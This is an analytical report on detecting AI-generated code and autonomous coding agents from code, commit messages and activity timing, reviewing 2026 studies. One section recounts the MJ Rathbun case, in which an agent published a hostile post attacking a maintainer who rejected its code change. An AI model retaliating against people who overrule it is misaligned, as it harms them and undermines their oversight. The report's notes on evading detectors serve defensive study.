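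Subhiksha G, Sanjai M and colleagues (2026) report the clearest contrast in *Team Duo at SemEval-2026 Task 13*. Their version of CodeBERT had an F1 of 0.99 on familiar data and 0.35 on unfamiliar data. On the unfamiliar data, it still caught 88% of the machine-made code, but its precision was 0.22, so nearly four in five of its flags were wrong.

Better preparation recovered some of the lost performance. Ispas and Nisioi finished sixth of 81 teams with a macro F1 of 0.74. In training, they randomly removed comments, file headers and literal values so that their models couldn't rely on them. They also held back one language at a time to test the models on an unfamiliar one. Even then, CodeBERT misclassified 20% of the JavaScript samples they checked, compared with 14% for C++ and Java.

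Code length can be a misleading clue to machine authorship. Across the training data as a whole, machine-made samples averaged 1,053 characters and human ones 600, but in C++ and Java the human samples were longer. A detector that learned from the Python samples to treat long code as machine-made would have been wrong about two of the three training languages.

The choice of threshold mattered as much as the choice of model. The best model in *mcdok at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (Skurla, Macko and Simko, 2026) scored 0.48 when it flagged all code it rated above 50%, and 0.70 when it flagged only code it rated at 100%. The model ranked the samples fairly well but was overconfident about almost all of them. An investigator can run into the same problem without noticing. Finding the right threshold for a repository requires code of known authorship from that repository, and older commits can supply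 only human-written examples.

### Files with more than one author

All of these scores come from tests that count each sample as the work of either a person or a model. Orel and colleagues included mixed code in another part of their test, where detectors classified samples as "human", "machine", "hybrid" or "adversarial" (written to pass as human). The best detector labelled 39% of the hybrid samples correctly and 58% as entirely machine-made. If a person had a model rewrite or finish their code, this detector would probably attribute all of it to the model.

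Identifying which lines came from the model would be more useful. In *HybridCodeAuthorship*, Patterson, Wang and Faulkner (2026) tested whether detectors can do this. They started with Python files from a 2019 collection of public repositories, which predates the wide use of coding assistants, so they could be fairly confident that people had written every line. A language model chose parts of each file, replaced them with comments describing what the missing code should do, and then wrote new code from those comments. The researchers used three models in this way and left a tenth of the files unchanged so that detectors couldn't rely on every file containing machine-written code.

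The result was 10,488 mixed files with 2.8 million lines, of which 17% were machine-made. The labels came from comparing each file with its original. Unchanged lines counted as human, even if a model had happened to reproduce them exactly.

Patterson and colleagues tested two detectors, including DroidDetect, a fine-tuned code model. DroidDetect found 99% of the substantive lines written by the OpenAI model GPT-OSS-120b, but only 27% of the lines it flagged were machine-made. For another model, Llama 4 Scout, that share fell to 6%. DroidDetect was flagging nearly every line, which guarantees high recall but doesn't help determine who wrote a particular line.

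AIGCode Detector, which uses probabilities, looks better, with a best F1 of 0.56 on single lines and 0.48 on blocks of neighbouring lines by the same author. However, several of its F1 scores are lower than both the precision and the recall beside them. That can't happen when all three describe the same class, so the figures are probably averages over human and machine lines. Random guessing would also score up to about 0.5 on such an average. The best published result for line-level detection on these files is therefore only slightly better than chance. A single line contains very few choices, and the changes in a real commit are often just a few lines long.

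### Naming the model

Some investigators, such as those at AI companies, also need to know which model wrote the code. Two studies by largely the same researchers suggest that identifying the model is quite easy, but other tests suggest that it is very hard. Most of the difference comes from the design of the tests.

Bisztray and colleagues gave 4,000 programming tasks to eight language models and collected 32,000 C programs. Their detector, CodeT5-Authorship, is a code model fine-tuned on 80% of the programs and tested on the rest. It identified which of five models from different companies had written a program with 95.4% accuracy, and distinguished GPT-4.1 from GPT-4o, two closely related OpenAI models, with 97.6% accuracy. Comments were the most informative feature. When the team removed them, the accuracy of a simpler model, BERT, fell from 92.7% to 85.5% on the five-model task.

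Tihanyi and colleagues repeated the test in JavaScript with 20 models. Each model wrote ten solutions to each of 250 tasks, for a total of 50,000 programs. The best detector scored 95.8% when it had to pick which of five OpenAI models wrote a program. With all 20 models, where guessing would score 5%, it scored 88.5% according to the abstract and 86.0% according to the detailed results.

In JavaScript, the detector still identified the right one of 20 models 83.6% of the time after a tool had stripped the comments and shortened the names. The researchers think it relied on structure and on data flow (how values pass from one variable to another). Solutions by the same model matched in data flow about twice as closely as solutions by different models. The two studies are compatible, since a detector can use comments when they are present and structure when they aren't. Together they are good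 evidence that models have distinct coding habits, at least when they write a complete program from a short request.

Real cases are harder than these tests, partly because the studies used repetitive prompts. The 4,000 tasks in the C study came from only 300 templates, such as a request to sort an array of a given size with bubble sort. Each model therefore answered each template about 13 times with different details, and the researchers removed only exact duplicates. If they divided the programs at random, a test program that sorts 40 numbers probably had near-duplicates by the same model in the training data. The detector could then succeed by recognising how GPT-4.1 writes bubble sort, which would help little with a program that does something new. The JavaScript study has the same weakness, because every model solved every task ten times.

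Both teams checked for this with new prompts. In the more informative check, Tihanyi and colleagues tested a detector on 500 programs for tasks it had never seen, and accuracy fell by only one or two percentage points. So repeated tasks probably explain little of that detector's success. But the check covered only OpenAI's models, and the new tasks were again requests for complete server programs, so it doesn't show how the detector would do on a patch to someone else's code.

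The fixed list of candidate authors is a bigger problem. Both studies used closed-set attribution, in which the true author is always on the list. If a detector trained to distinguish five models receives a program by a sixth, its five probabilities must still add up to 100%, so it might give 90% to the model with the most similar style. That 90% means only that this model fits much better than the other four. Neither list had an entry for human authors, so a program written by a person would also be attributed to a model. An investigator who uses such a detector first needs separate evidence that a machine wrote the code, which is hard to get, as the tests on unfamiliar code show.

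Scores were much lower when Orel and colleagues asked detectors to choose between "human" and 11 families of related models. The average macro F1 was 0.15 on code from models in the training data and 0.05 on code from new models in the same families, so training on a family's older models hardly helped detectors recognize its newer ones.

The best detector in that test scored 0.33. It recognised 81% of the code from OpenAI, whose family contained only two closely related models, but just 7% of the code from DeepSeek. It labelled almost half of StarCoder's output as human, probably because StarCoder was trained mainly on code that people had written. In SemEval's version of this task, Ispas and Nisioi came seventh of 34 teams with a score of 0.42. They found that the number of training examples didn't explain which models were hardest to recognise. Some models write similar code, as one would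 expect if they were trained on much the same public code.

The newest models in these studies date from 2025, so a detector trained on their code has probably had no training on code from the model behind an agent under investigation at the end of 2026. If only a few models are plausible candidates, testing them directly should work better than using a ready-made detector. The investigator can give each candidate the same task in a copy of the same repository, repeat it many times and see which model's solutions most resemble the disputed code. Including several models that nobody suspects shows how close a resemblance can arise by chance. However, the comparison requires a good guess at the original instructions, and it becomes impossible once a provider has withdrawn the model.

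## Testing commits and pull requests

Besides the code, an investigator can examine the message or description of a commit or pull request, its size and the number of files it changes. These features can form a behavioural fingerprint, a pattern in how an agent works or describes its work that remains after someone removes the signatures. Ghaleb's studies of pull requests report scores of up to 0.97 for recognising agents this way. Horikawa and colleagues found that most of the commits their detectors flagged carried the label "human", which conflicts with Ghaleb's results less than it seems to.

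### Naming the agent behind a pull request

*Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (Ghaleb, 2026) analysed 33,580 pull requests by Codex, Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. They came from AIDev, the dataset that takes its labels from declared marks. The study measured 53 features of each pull request, including the length of the commit messages, the number of loops in the code and the hour of submission, then dropped 12 that largely duplicated others. It used the remaining 41 to train an XGBoost model to identify the agent. XGBoost builds decision trees one after another, with each new tree trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones.

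XGBoost reached an F1 of 0.972 in identifying which of five agents wrote a pull request. This average weights each agent by its number of pull requests, and Codex supplied 65% of them. Codex and Copilot both scored 0.99, but Claude Code, with only 458 pull requests, scored 0.67. The unweighted average across the five agents was 0.89. XGBoost missed 43% of Claude Code's pull requests and attributed 137 of them to Devin.

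The study had no human pull requests, so its score doesn't measure how well the method can tell agents' pull requests from humans'. It also left in the agents' signatures. The most informative feature was the share of commit messages with more than one line, and a "Co-Authored-By" trailer adds a line to any message. Much of what had looked like writing style was due to these signatures. When Ghaleb removed such marks in the later AgenTag study, the share of multi-line messages fell from 84% to 28% for Devin and from 55% to 2% for Copilot.

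The first study also misinterpreted its results for Codex, which stood out because its messages were short. The study described them as unusually detailed because the best feature for recognising Codex was whether a message had multiple lines. But a feature's importance score shows only that it separates one agent from the others, not whether that agent has more or less of it.

### How AgenTag works

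AgenTag uses four inputs:

- the title and description of the pull request
- its commit messages
- the lines of code it adds
- 41 behavioural features, such as the number of commits and how evenly the changes are spread across files

It first removes self-disclosure by deleting trailers, then links to tools and the standard text that vendors insert, and finally any tool names left in ordinary sentences. The last step is deliberately broad, so it also deletes the word "cursor" from a sentence about databases.

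Language models then turn each text into a list of several hundred numbers, so that similar texts get similar lists. A small neural network combines the inputs and reduces them to 128 numbers, which serve as coordinates. Contrastive training adjusts the network whenever it places two pull requests by the same agent far apart, or two by different agents close together, so each agent's work gradually gathers in its own region. AgenTag averages the coordinates of an agent's training examples to find the centre of that region, called the centroid.

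To judge a new pull request, AgenTag compares its coordinates **x** with each centroid **c**:

similarity = (**x** · **c**) / (|**x**| |**c**|).

The result is 1 if the two point in the same direction from the origin and 0 if they are at right angles. If a pull request scores 0.92 against Devin's centroid, 0.55 against Cursor's and less against the others, AgenTag names Devin. If the highest score were 0.40 and the investigator had set a minimum of 0.60, AgenTag would reject all five agents and report an unknown agent. This is open-set attribution, which allows for an author that is new to the detector. To enrol a new agent, AgenTag averages the coordinates of ten of the agent's pull requests and adds the result as another centroid, without retraining the network.

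With the marks removed, AgenTag's weighted F1 for identifying the agent was 0.96. The unweighted average over the five agents was lower, at 0.84, because Claude Code scored only 0.56. XGBoost did about as well using only the 41 behavioural features, so the benefit of contrastive training is in rejecting and enrolling agents.

Nearly all of the useful information was in the text. In a test with more equal numbers of pull requests from each agent, the titles, descriptions and commit messages together scored 0.89. The code alone scored 0.59, and adding it to the other inputs didn't help. Ghaleb tried four ways of representing the code and got weak results from all of them. The habits that did distinguish the agents are easy to check by eye:

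| Agent | Habits after the marks were removed |
|---|---|
| Codex | Short titles, descriptions and commit messages (median message 35 characters) |
| Copilot | First commit called "Initial plan" (97% of pull requests); link to the issue (84%) |
| Devin | Long commit messages, often with a prefix such as "feat:" |
| Cursor | Plain descriptions with few bullet points |
| Claude Code | Summary line followed by bullet points (74%; median message 231 characters) |

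The pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025, and these habits shifted even within those months. When AgenTag was trained on the earliest 70% of pull requests and tested on the rest, its F1 for Claude Code dropped to 0.43. An investigator should therefore check the habits against recent examples before relying on them.

Removing the marks reduced AgenTag's performance only slightly for most agents. When it used only text, its weighted F1 fell from 0.97 to 0.95, but its F1 for Claude Code fell from 0.72 to 0.45. AIDev's labels for Claude Code come from those marks, so the 0.72 partly measures how well a detector can rediscover the label.

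Ghaleb also tested whether AgenTag could tell if an agent or a person made a pull request, which is usually the first thing maintainers ask. On equal numbers of each, it reached an F1 of 0.89 with all four inputs and 0.85 with the title and description alone. Some of this accuracy could come from differences between repositories, since AIDev draws its human examples from more popular ones. The strictest check used only the 810 repositories that had both kinds of pull request, and kept the training and test repositories separate. The version using only titles and descriptions still scored 0.81 on it.

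To test AgenTag on unseen agents, Ghaleb left each of the five agents out of training in turn. The average AUC was 0.84, where AUC is the chance that a pull request by a known agent lies closer to a centroid than one by the missing agent. The test again included no human pull requests, so it doesn't show whether AgenTag could tell a new agent from a person, since either might have a low similarity to every centroid. Enrolling the missing agent from ten examples worked less well, with an average F1 of 0.67 over all five agents.

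### Single commits at their real proportions

Horikawa and colleagues set a harder test in October 2026. They collected 7,837,946 commits from 1,226 established repositories over three 15-month periods: one before language-model assistants, one before coding agents, and one from June 2025 to August 2026, when agents were in use. The last period has about 170,000 agent commits, 83% of them by Claude Code, and 2.65 million commits labelled human.

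The team masked the signatures by deleting attribution lines, links and vendor templates and replacing the remaining tool names with a placeholder. They kept the training and test repositories separate so that a detector couldn't succeed by learning which projects use agents heavily. They also tested the detectors at the proportions they had found, with agents making 5.9% of the commits.

These are the main results on the full test set of 2.7 million commits. XGBoost used 32 features, and TF-IDF used the words and symbols in the text.

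| Detector | ROC AUC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.792 | 0.184 | 0.473 |
| TF-IDF, message and code change | 0.859 | 0.332 | 0.497 |
| TF-IDF, message only | 0.859 | 0.320 | 0.534 |
| TF-IDF, code change only | 0.716 | 0.146 | 0.388 |

The most precise detector flagged about 80,000 of the 160,000 agent commits in the test set and about 160,000 of the 2.5 million human ones. Its false positive rate was only 6%, but two-thirds of the commits it flagged were human.

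More capable models didn't solve the problem. On a smaller sample of 4,000 commits, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol read each commit's message and code change and scored how likely an agent was to have made the commit. Given 16 labelled examples, it reached an AUC of 0.80, but its precision would be 0.14 at the real share of agent commits. A detector built on CodeBERT ranked the commits best, with an AUC of 0.85 from the message alone, but its precision would be only 0.17.

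### Most of the signal is length

A typical Claude Code message had 73 words, and a typical human message in the same repositories had 10 (both figures are medians of each repository's median). When Horikawa and colleagues removed the message features from XGBoost, its AUC fell from 0.792 to 0.645. Removing any other group of features made almost no difference. A detector that used only the numbers of words in the message, changed lines and changed files scored 0.789, nearly as high as with all 32 features.

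The code itself was a poor predictor, as it had been for AgenTag. TF-IDF reached an AUC of 0.716 from the code change alone. On the smaller sample, CodeBERT reached 0.589 and TF-IDF reached 0.621. These scores partly reflect the size of the change, because larger changes contain more distinct words and symbols.

To measure how well the classifiers worked without size cues, the team paired each agent commit with a human commit from the same repository, language and month, with a similar message length and similar numbers of changed lines and files. For Claude Code, XGBoost's AUC fell from 0.786 to 0.543, which is little better than guessing, and TF-IDF's fell from 0.860 to 0.600. Copilot remained easier to recognise, with an AUC of 0.692 for XGBoost and 0.737 for TF-IDF.

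If agents really do write longer messages, length is evidence, so the drop doesn't make the original scores wrong. But anyone can change the length of an agent's messages with one line of instructions, such as "keep commit messages under ten words". These detectors will also misidentify as Claude Code a developer who explains a large change in three careful paragraphs, and the remaining features will do almost nothing to correct the error.

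A tool's signature can easily be mistaken for its style. Copilot's work often includes the line "Initial plan", which Ghaleb counts as a habit. Horikawa and colleagues treat it as a leftover signature and removed it from TF-IDF's input. When they restored it, along with the co-author trailers, TF-IDF's AUC for Copilot on the paired commits rose from 0.737 to 0.907. An investigator can use the line as a clue whether it is a habit or a signature, but it comes from Copilot's workflow, so it won't help to recognise the same model in another tool.

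### Unfamiliar agents and later months

Investigators will eventually encounter an agent that wasn't in the training data. To test this case, Horikawa and colleagues left one agent at a time out of training, along with every repository in which it appeared. When they left out Claude Code, XGBoost detected it with an AUC of 0.702 and TF-IDF with an AUC of 0.524. TF-IDF had been the best detector on familiar agents, but the vocabulary it had learned from them barely helped it detect Claude Code. For Copilot, XGBoost scored 0.706 and TF-IDF 0.630.

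The threshold transferred even less well than the ranking. The team set it the usual way, at the value that worked best on the known agents. At that threshold, XGBoost found only 0.5% of Claude Code's commits. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 raised this to 12%. A project that scanned its history with such a detector could find almost nothing and wrongly conclude that nobody was using agents.

The results for less common agents look better, with AUCs of about 0.9 for Cursor, Devin and Jules. But they are based on few commits (only 75 for Devin) and may partly reflect the wordy Claude Code messages in the training data. The flags were also unreliable, and for Jules the precision was only 0.021 despite an AUC of 0.921.

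A detector can also become less or more accurate over time without being changed. Horikawa and colleagues trained XGBoost on commits from June 2025 and didn't update it afterwards. Its AUC for Copilot was 0.83 in July 2025, 0.61 in May 2026 and 0.78 in August 2026. If the detector had simply been becoming outdated, its AUC wouldn't have recovered. The likely cause is a change in how Copilot's work reached the main branch. The share of Copilot's messages with an "Initial plan" line fell from 26% in February 2026 to 9% in April and then rose again.

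For Claude Code, the AUC of the unchanged detector stayed between 0.67 and 0.78, but the detector never found more than 9% of Claude Code's commits in any later month. Its precision rose from 0.03 to 0.32 because Claude Code's share of the test commits grew from 0.3% to 10.8%, not because the detector had improved.

Retraining on data up to July 2026 helped in some cases. TF-IDF's AUC for Claude Code in August rose from 0.631 to 0.801. XGBoost improved less, from 0.705 to 0.752, and showed no clear gain for Copilot. Anyone running such a detector therefore has to keep collecting labelled commits and test it on each agent separately.

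### Why the two sets of results look contradictory

Most of the apparent conflict comes from the proportion of agents in the tests. AgenTag's F1 of 0.89 comes from equal numbers of agent and human pull requests. Suppose it means that AgenTag catches 89% of the agents' pull requests and wrongly flags 11% of the human ones. If agents made only 5.9% of the pull requests, as they did of Horikawa and colleagues' commits, its precision would be

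(0.89 × 0.059) / (0.89 × 0.059 + 0.11 × 0.941) ≈ 0.34.

That is almost the same as the 0.332 that Horikawa and colleagues found, although AgenTag would catch far more of the agents. Their CodeBERT detector had an F1 of 0.78 on equal numbers of agent and human commits, close to the 0.77 that AgenTag got from commit messages in its balanced test. At the real proportions, the CodeBERT detector's precision was 0.17.

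A high score can also be misleading even when the sample isn't balanced. Two in three of TF-IDF's flags on the full test set were wrong, but its weighted F1 was still 0.92 because that measure gives most of the weight to the human commits.

The second difference is that a pull request usually provides more evidence than a commit. It has a title, a description and often several commit messages, and AgenTag reads them all together. A single commit may have only a five-word message. Some of the evidence is also lost when a project squashes a pull request. *The Ground Is Shifting* (2026) found that between 35% and 65% of merged pull requests in the projects it examined contained several commits, which squashing would combine. In 39% of larger public projects, at least one commit had the title format that GitHub gives to squashed pull requests. An investigator who can still open the original pull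 request should test it instead of the squashed commit.

The tests also separated repositories differently. In the test that gave AgenTag's 0.89, pull requests from the same repository could appear in both training and test data. The 0.81 from its stricter check is the fairer comparison with Horikawa and colleagues' results. By the same calculation as above, 0.81 would give a precision of about 0.21 at a 5.9% share.

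Finally, the two datasets contain different agents. Codex made 65% of the pull requests in Ghaleb's data, but Horikawa and colleagues left it out. Claude Code made 83% of the agent commits in their data and 1.4% of the pull requests in Ghaleb's. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, found the same split on a much larger scale. AIDev lists 814,522 pull requests by Codex, but they found only 843 of its commits. For Claude Code, they found 850,157 commits, against 5,137 pull requests in AIDev. They attribute the gap partly to squashing, which erases Codex's name from the commit record, whereas Claude Code usually signs commits directly.

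So the two lines of research mostly study different agents, the easiest to recognise in one and one of the hardest in the other. Their results agree fairly well where they overlap. AgenTag performed worst on Claude Code, which stood out in Horikawa and colleagues' data mostly by the length of its messages and changes.

### What the labels leave uncertain

Both studies use signed work to identify what agent work looks like, then remove the signatures and treat the result as a stand-in for undisclosed work. But people who turn signatures off may differ from those who leave them on. They might also ask for short messages or rewrite the agent's text themselves, and a detector trained on signed work could then miss their work. Neither study tests this, because doing so would require unsigned commits whose authorship was recorded another way.

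The human labels are uncertain too, since 5% of AIDev's human pull requests contain disclosures. Ghaleb had AgenTag score all the human pull requests with the marks removed, and 39% of those it rated above 0.9 had originally contained a disclosure. Because the disclosures weren't in the text it scored, AgenTag was detecting something real about how agents write. Agents that left no mark probably wrote some of the other pull requests counted as false alarms.

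As a rough illustration, if 5% of the commits Horikawa and colleagues labelled human were unsigned agent work, and TF-IDF flagged half of these, as it did with signed work, then about 63,000 of its 160,000 false alarms would be correct detections. Its true precision would be about 60% instead of 33%. If unsigned commits have shorter messages, TF-IDF would flag fewer of them and the correction would be smaller. Horikawa and colleagues say they don't know in which direction the label errors bias their results.

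Unsigned agent work may also explain why commits labelled human have come to look more like agents' commits. Within the same repositories, these commits' messages grew longer and the number of changed lines per file rose across the three periods. XGBoost separated agent commits from human commits with an AUC of 0.841 when the human commits predated coding agents, and 0.792 when they came from the same period as the agent commits. Other possible explanations are that people picked up agents' habits or let a model write their messages.

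*Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) found that the median commit labelled human added 10 lines in older projects and 29 in projects created after August 2025. The paper calls such a jump implausible for human work and hypothesises that many of the commits came from agents with their signatures turned off. However, newer projects may have larger commits simply because so much of their code is new.

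When a detector flags a commit without an agent's marks, the flag deserves more weight if the repository contains files that configure an agent. Many projects store instructions for Claude Code in a CLAUDE.md file or a .claude folder. Khosravani and Mockus found these in 21,078 projects, 36% of which had no commit with Claude's marks in the period they examined. Some of those projects may have set the agent up and never used it.

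### What a maintainer can do with a score

A maintainer first needs to know how common agents are in the project. If TF-IDF's recall and false positive rate stayed the same, its precision would be 7% in a project where agents made 1% of the commits and 77% where they made 30%. Both rates occur in real projects. Robbes and colleagues found that, among new projects with signs of agent use, agents assisted with about 30% of commits in the median project. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) found agent marks on 34% of the merged Java pull requests in its collection. A maintainer can get a minimum figure by counting the commits signed by agents in the repository's recent history.

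A score is most useful for deciding what to review first. Of the 1% of commits that XGBoost scored highest in Horikawa and colleagues' study, 32% came from agents, compared with 6% of all commits. A reviewer with little time would therefore find agents' work about five times as often as by picking commits at random. But the top 1% contained only 5% of all agent commits, so a reviewer would learn little about the rest from it. Since a high score mostly indicates a long message and a large change, the reviewer would also start with changes that need more attention whoever made them.

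A reviewer can use the same score as a reason to ask how a contributor made a change, but it is a poor reason to close the pull request or accuse the contributor. Researchers can also use it to find mislabelled examples, as Ghaleb did, provided a person then reads them.

If the account has a long history, a maintainer can check whether the commit resembles the account's earlier work. Ravich and Fire (2026), in *Stylometric Defenses Against Author Impersonation in Software Repositories*, trained a model on more than 20 years of Linux kernel commits to judge whether two commits have the same author. It reached an AUC of 0.93 on developers who were not in its training data. The AUC was 0.931 with commit messages alone and 0.907 with code changes alone, so code seems to be more useful for identifying which person made a commit than for detecting whether an agent did.

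Ravich and Fire then applied the model to a 2021 break-in, in which attackers added two forged commits to the programming language PHP under the names of its maintainers. The method ranked 26,680 commits by how far each departed from the recent work of the same account. A reviewer starting at the top would have had to read 274 genuine commits to find both forgeries. Ravich and Fire recommend using such rankings to order a review queue and advise against blocking commits automatically. They did not identify AI-assisted commits in their data, so the method is untested at detecting when a developer starts using an agent. It also needs a stable history for comparison. The PHP test excluded anyone with fewer than 50 earlier commits, which rules out most newcomers, whose work maintainers know least about.

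## Judging from timing whether an account runs itself

Code-hosting sites and social platforms record when an account acts, so timing can be evidence even if the account's code and messages look ordinary. Investigators mostly use timing to judge whether an agent acted autonomously, meaning without step-by-step direction from a person. They look for activity that never stops for sleep or that follows a schedule.

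### Sleepless accounts and regular ones

People sleep, so an account that one person runs by hand usually has a gap of several hours every day or two. An investigator can check for this by finding the longest gap between the account's actions. If the account was active for days with no gap longer than an hour or two, a program probably produced at least some of the activity. The main alternative is that several people share the account. The investigator should rely on times that the platform recorded, since users can change the dates inside a commit.

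Many agents also wake on a timer, and someone acting on impulse rarely keeps such even intervals. The usual measure of evenness is the coefficient of variation:

coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps / mean gap.

Suppose an agent's last five gaps between posts were 4.0, 4.1, 3.9, 4.0 and 4.0 hours. The mean is 4 hours and the standard deviation is about 0.06 hours, so the coefficient of variation is about 0.02. A person who posts a few times each evening might have gaps of 1, 2, 14, 1 and 2 hours. The mean is again 4 hours, but the standard deviation is about 5 hours and the coefficient is about 1.25.

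Posting at completely random moments gives a coefficient of about 1. Values well below that suggest a timer, and higher values mean the actions come in clusters with long pauses between them. People often post in clusters, but so do many programs.

### The 59 hours of MJ Rathbun

In February 2026, a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun submitted a change to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. The account presented itself as MJ Rathbun, an AI agent running on OpenClaw, open-source software for running agents continuously on one's own machine. Scott Shambaugh, a matplotlib maintainer, rejected the change. A post of about 1,100 words attacking Shambaugh then appeared on the agent's blog.

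Shambaugh asked the public for help analysing the account's activity, and Robert Lehmann replied with a spreadsheet showing how. The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* reports that the account acted at regular intervals for 59 hours, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, including three nights. The attack came eight hours into this period. Shambaugh considered the pattern good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously at the time.

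The 59-hour run is good evidence of automation. One person could hardly have kept going by hand for that long, and it is very unlikely that a team worked in shifts to imitate a bot. The run is much weaker evidence of who decided to publish the attack, because an operator can send an agent an instruction at any moment without disturbing its schedule, and GitHub's public record wouldn't show the message.

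The attack also came early in the run. A person could easily have been at the keyboard for the first eight hours, and only the next 51 hours make that implausible for the run as a whole. The steady rhythm suggests the same program was running all along, but Shambaugh doesn't give a coefficient of variation or any other measure of how steady it was.

Shambaugh also plotted the activity by time of day. For a human account, such a plot can show when the person sleeps and suggest a time zone. The method failed here because the agent was often responding to other people, so the plot mostly reflected when users in the United States were active. An agent that runs all night can therefore seem to follow a human schedule. Leaving out replies should help if enough other actions remain.

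### What the operator said

In a later post on The Shamblog, Shambaugh published a statement from the agent's operator, who stayed anonymous but was able to post on the agent's blog, which is evidence of control over it. The operator described the agent as a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software, and reported telling it to set up cron reminders (tasks a computer runs at set times) to check for mentions, find projects and submit code. That would explain the regular intervals.

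The operator claimed to have supervised the agent with replies of five to ten words, such as "you respond, dont ask me", and not to have reviewed the attack before it was published. When the agent reported the criticism that followed, the operator replied only that it should act more professionally. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* says the operator denied starting the attack or reading it beforehand. The operator's statement is less clear, because between two denials it says, "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". The most likely explanation is a missing "not", but this is the only first-hand account of what the operator told the agent.

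The operator also shared SOUL.md, the file that sets the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included the instructions "Don't stand down" and "call things out". Shambaugh found the file remarkably tame, with none of the usual tricks for getting a model to ignore its safety training.

### Shambaugh's odds

Shambaugh then gave odds for three explanations of the attack.

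| Explanation | Odds | Main evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote and published the post without instruction or approval | 75% | The code change, attack and apology all fell within the 59 hours; long posts followed one another too quickly for manual work; the operator denied directing it |
| The operator ordered or approved the post | 20% | The operator is anonymous, could send messages during the run and took six days to come forward; no logs exist beyond the GitHub activity |
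| A person posed as an AI | 5% | No attack of this kind had happened before; a study suggested that many supposed agents on Moltbook were people |

The 59-hour run is strong evidence against a person posing as an AI, but it barely helps to choose between the other two explanations. The agent would have kept the same hours whether or not its operator had typed one sentence ordering the attack. The writing speed has the same limitation, because an agent can research and write a long post just as quickly when a person asks for it.

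Shambaugh also compared punctuation. The agent's posts used plain apostrophes, while the operator's statement used curly ones, as if it had been pasted from a word processor. The statement also had spelling mistakes and was more rambling. This is decent evidence that the statement and the attack had different authors, but it doesn't show whether the operator had asked for the attack.

The choice between 75% and 20% therefore depends mostly on behaviour and testimony. The agent apologised and attacked nobody else, which Shambaugh thinks a troll would not have done. The attack stayed online after the apology. Shambaugh took this as a sign that the operator wasn't paying attention, but an operator who wanted the attack might also have left it up. The agent said it received corrective guidance only after the incident, but a language model's account of its own past is weak evidence. The operator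 had an obvious reason to deny involvement and could have invented the personality file. A personal estimate of 75% seems reasonable, but the timing alone would not justify it.

Even within the 75%, the operator may have written the combative personality file, or the agent may have made it more combative by editing it. OpenClaw's default file includes an invitation for agents to edit it. Shambaugh suspects a mix of both. Lines with spelling mistakes, such as "Your a scientific programming God!", look human, while others read like a model's writing. The operator didn't know when "Don't stand down" had entered the file.

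### Sorting Moltbook's accounts by regularity

The study behind Shambaugh's 5% is *The Moltbook Illusion*, by Ning Li of Tsinghua University. It found irregular timing in 54% of the accounts that had enough posts to classify on Moltbook, the social network for AI agents. Shambaugh misread this as an estimate that people masquerading as bots produced 54% of the network's activity.

Li's method relies on OpenClaw's "heartbeat", a timer that wakes an agent to check Moltbook and decide whether to post. Li reasoned that an agent left alone would post at fairly even intervals, and that a person telling it to post would make them less even. The study covers 226,938 posts by 55,932 accounts over Moltbook's first two weeks. Li calculated the coefficient of variation of the intervals between posts for the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, leaving out comments because agents often write those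 in response to others.

| Coefficient | Li's reading | Share of classified accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Autonomous | 15.3% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Ambiguous | 29.9% |
| Above 1.0 | Human-influenced | 54.8% |

The other 82% of accounts had posted too rarely to classify. The shares also depend heavily on the rules. Li's first version, dated five days earlier, required only three posts and covered ten days. It labelled 26.5% of accounts autonomous and 36.8% human-influenced.

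Li had no record of whether a person had prompted an account's posts, so in the first version Li checked the labels against other signs of human involvement, such as promotional language and owners whose Twitter accounts had no followers. These signs were more common among irregular accounts, and Li took the agreement as support for the method. In the later version, with more data and new rules, the agreement disappeared. The associations of timing with content and with ownership were both 0.04 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), and neither differed significantly from zero.

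Li now argues that the three signals measure different aspects of human involvement. That is possible, since an operator can schedule advertisements or occasionally prompt an agent to write philosophy. But the timing labels then lose the support that the first version claimed for them, and Li accepts that the main evidence for them is now a shutdown of the site.

### What the shutdown can and cannot confirm

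Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours after researchers found its database exposed. When it returned on February 3, every agent needed new login credentials. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% of accounts overall. Li concluded that people had reconnected the agents they were actively prompting, while agents left to run alone stayed offline until their operators noticed.

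This comparison is limited because both percentages come from the first version, before Li changed the rules. Under the new rules, 54.8% of all accounts are irregular, and the paper doesn't report a new figure for those that returned first. How early an account returned also depends on how soon its operator noticed the shutdown, and an attentive operator may still let an agent choose its own posts.

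Li also explains the restart in two incompatible ways. Li first attributes the 87.7% to regular agents needing their operators to log them in again. Elsewhere, Li reports that 47.9% of accounts were regular in the three days after the restart, and explains that such agents "required no manual reconfiguration" and resumed before people returned.

A more basic problem is that the shutdown itself makes timing irregular. Suppose an agent posts exactly every four hours except during the shutdown, so its record contains twenty 4-hour gaps and one 44-hour gap. The mean gap is 124/21, or about 5.9 hours, and the standard deviation is about 8.5 hours. This gives a coefficient of variation of about 1.4, so Li's thresholds would label the agent human-influenced even though its own schedule is perfectly regular.

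A longer record wouldn't rescue it. With *n* gaps of four hours and one of 44, the coefficient is

10√*n* / (*n* + 11).

This stays above 1 until *n* reaches 77, which takes almost 13 days of posting, but two weeks minus the shutdown leave room for only 73 normal gaps. More frequent posting raises the coefficient, because the shutdown is then longer relative to a normal gap. An agent that posted every half hour for the whole two weeks, except during the shutdown, would have a coefficient of about 3.1.

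Whether this happened depends on how Li handled the shutdown. Li reports removing gaps of less than a second, to exclude duplicate posts, and mentions no other exclusion, so the gap caused by the shutdown probably stayed in the calculation. If so, an agent that posted every four hours or more often could count as autonomous only if all its posts came before the shutdown or all came after it. The shutdown would also have inflated the 87.7%, because any account that posted both before it and soon after would have a long gap in its record.

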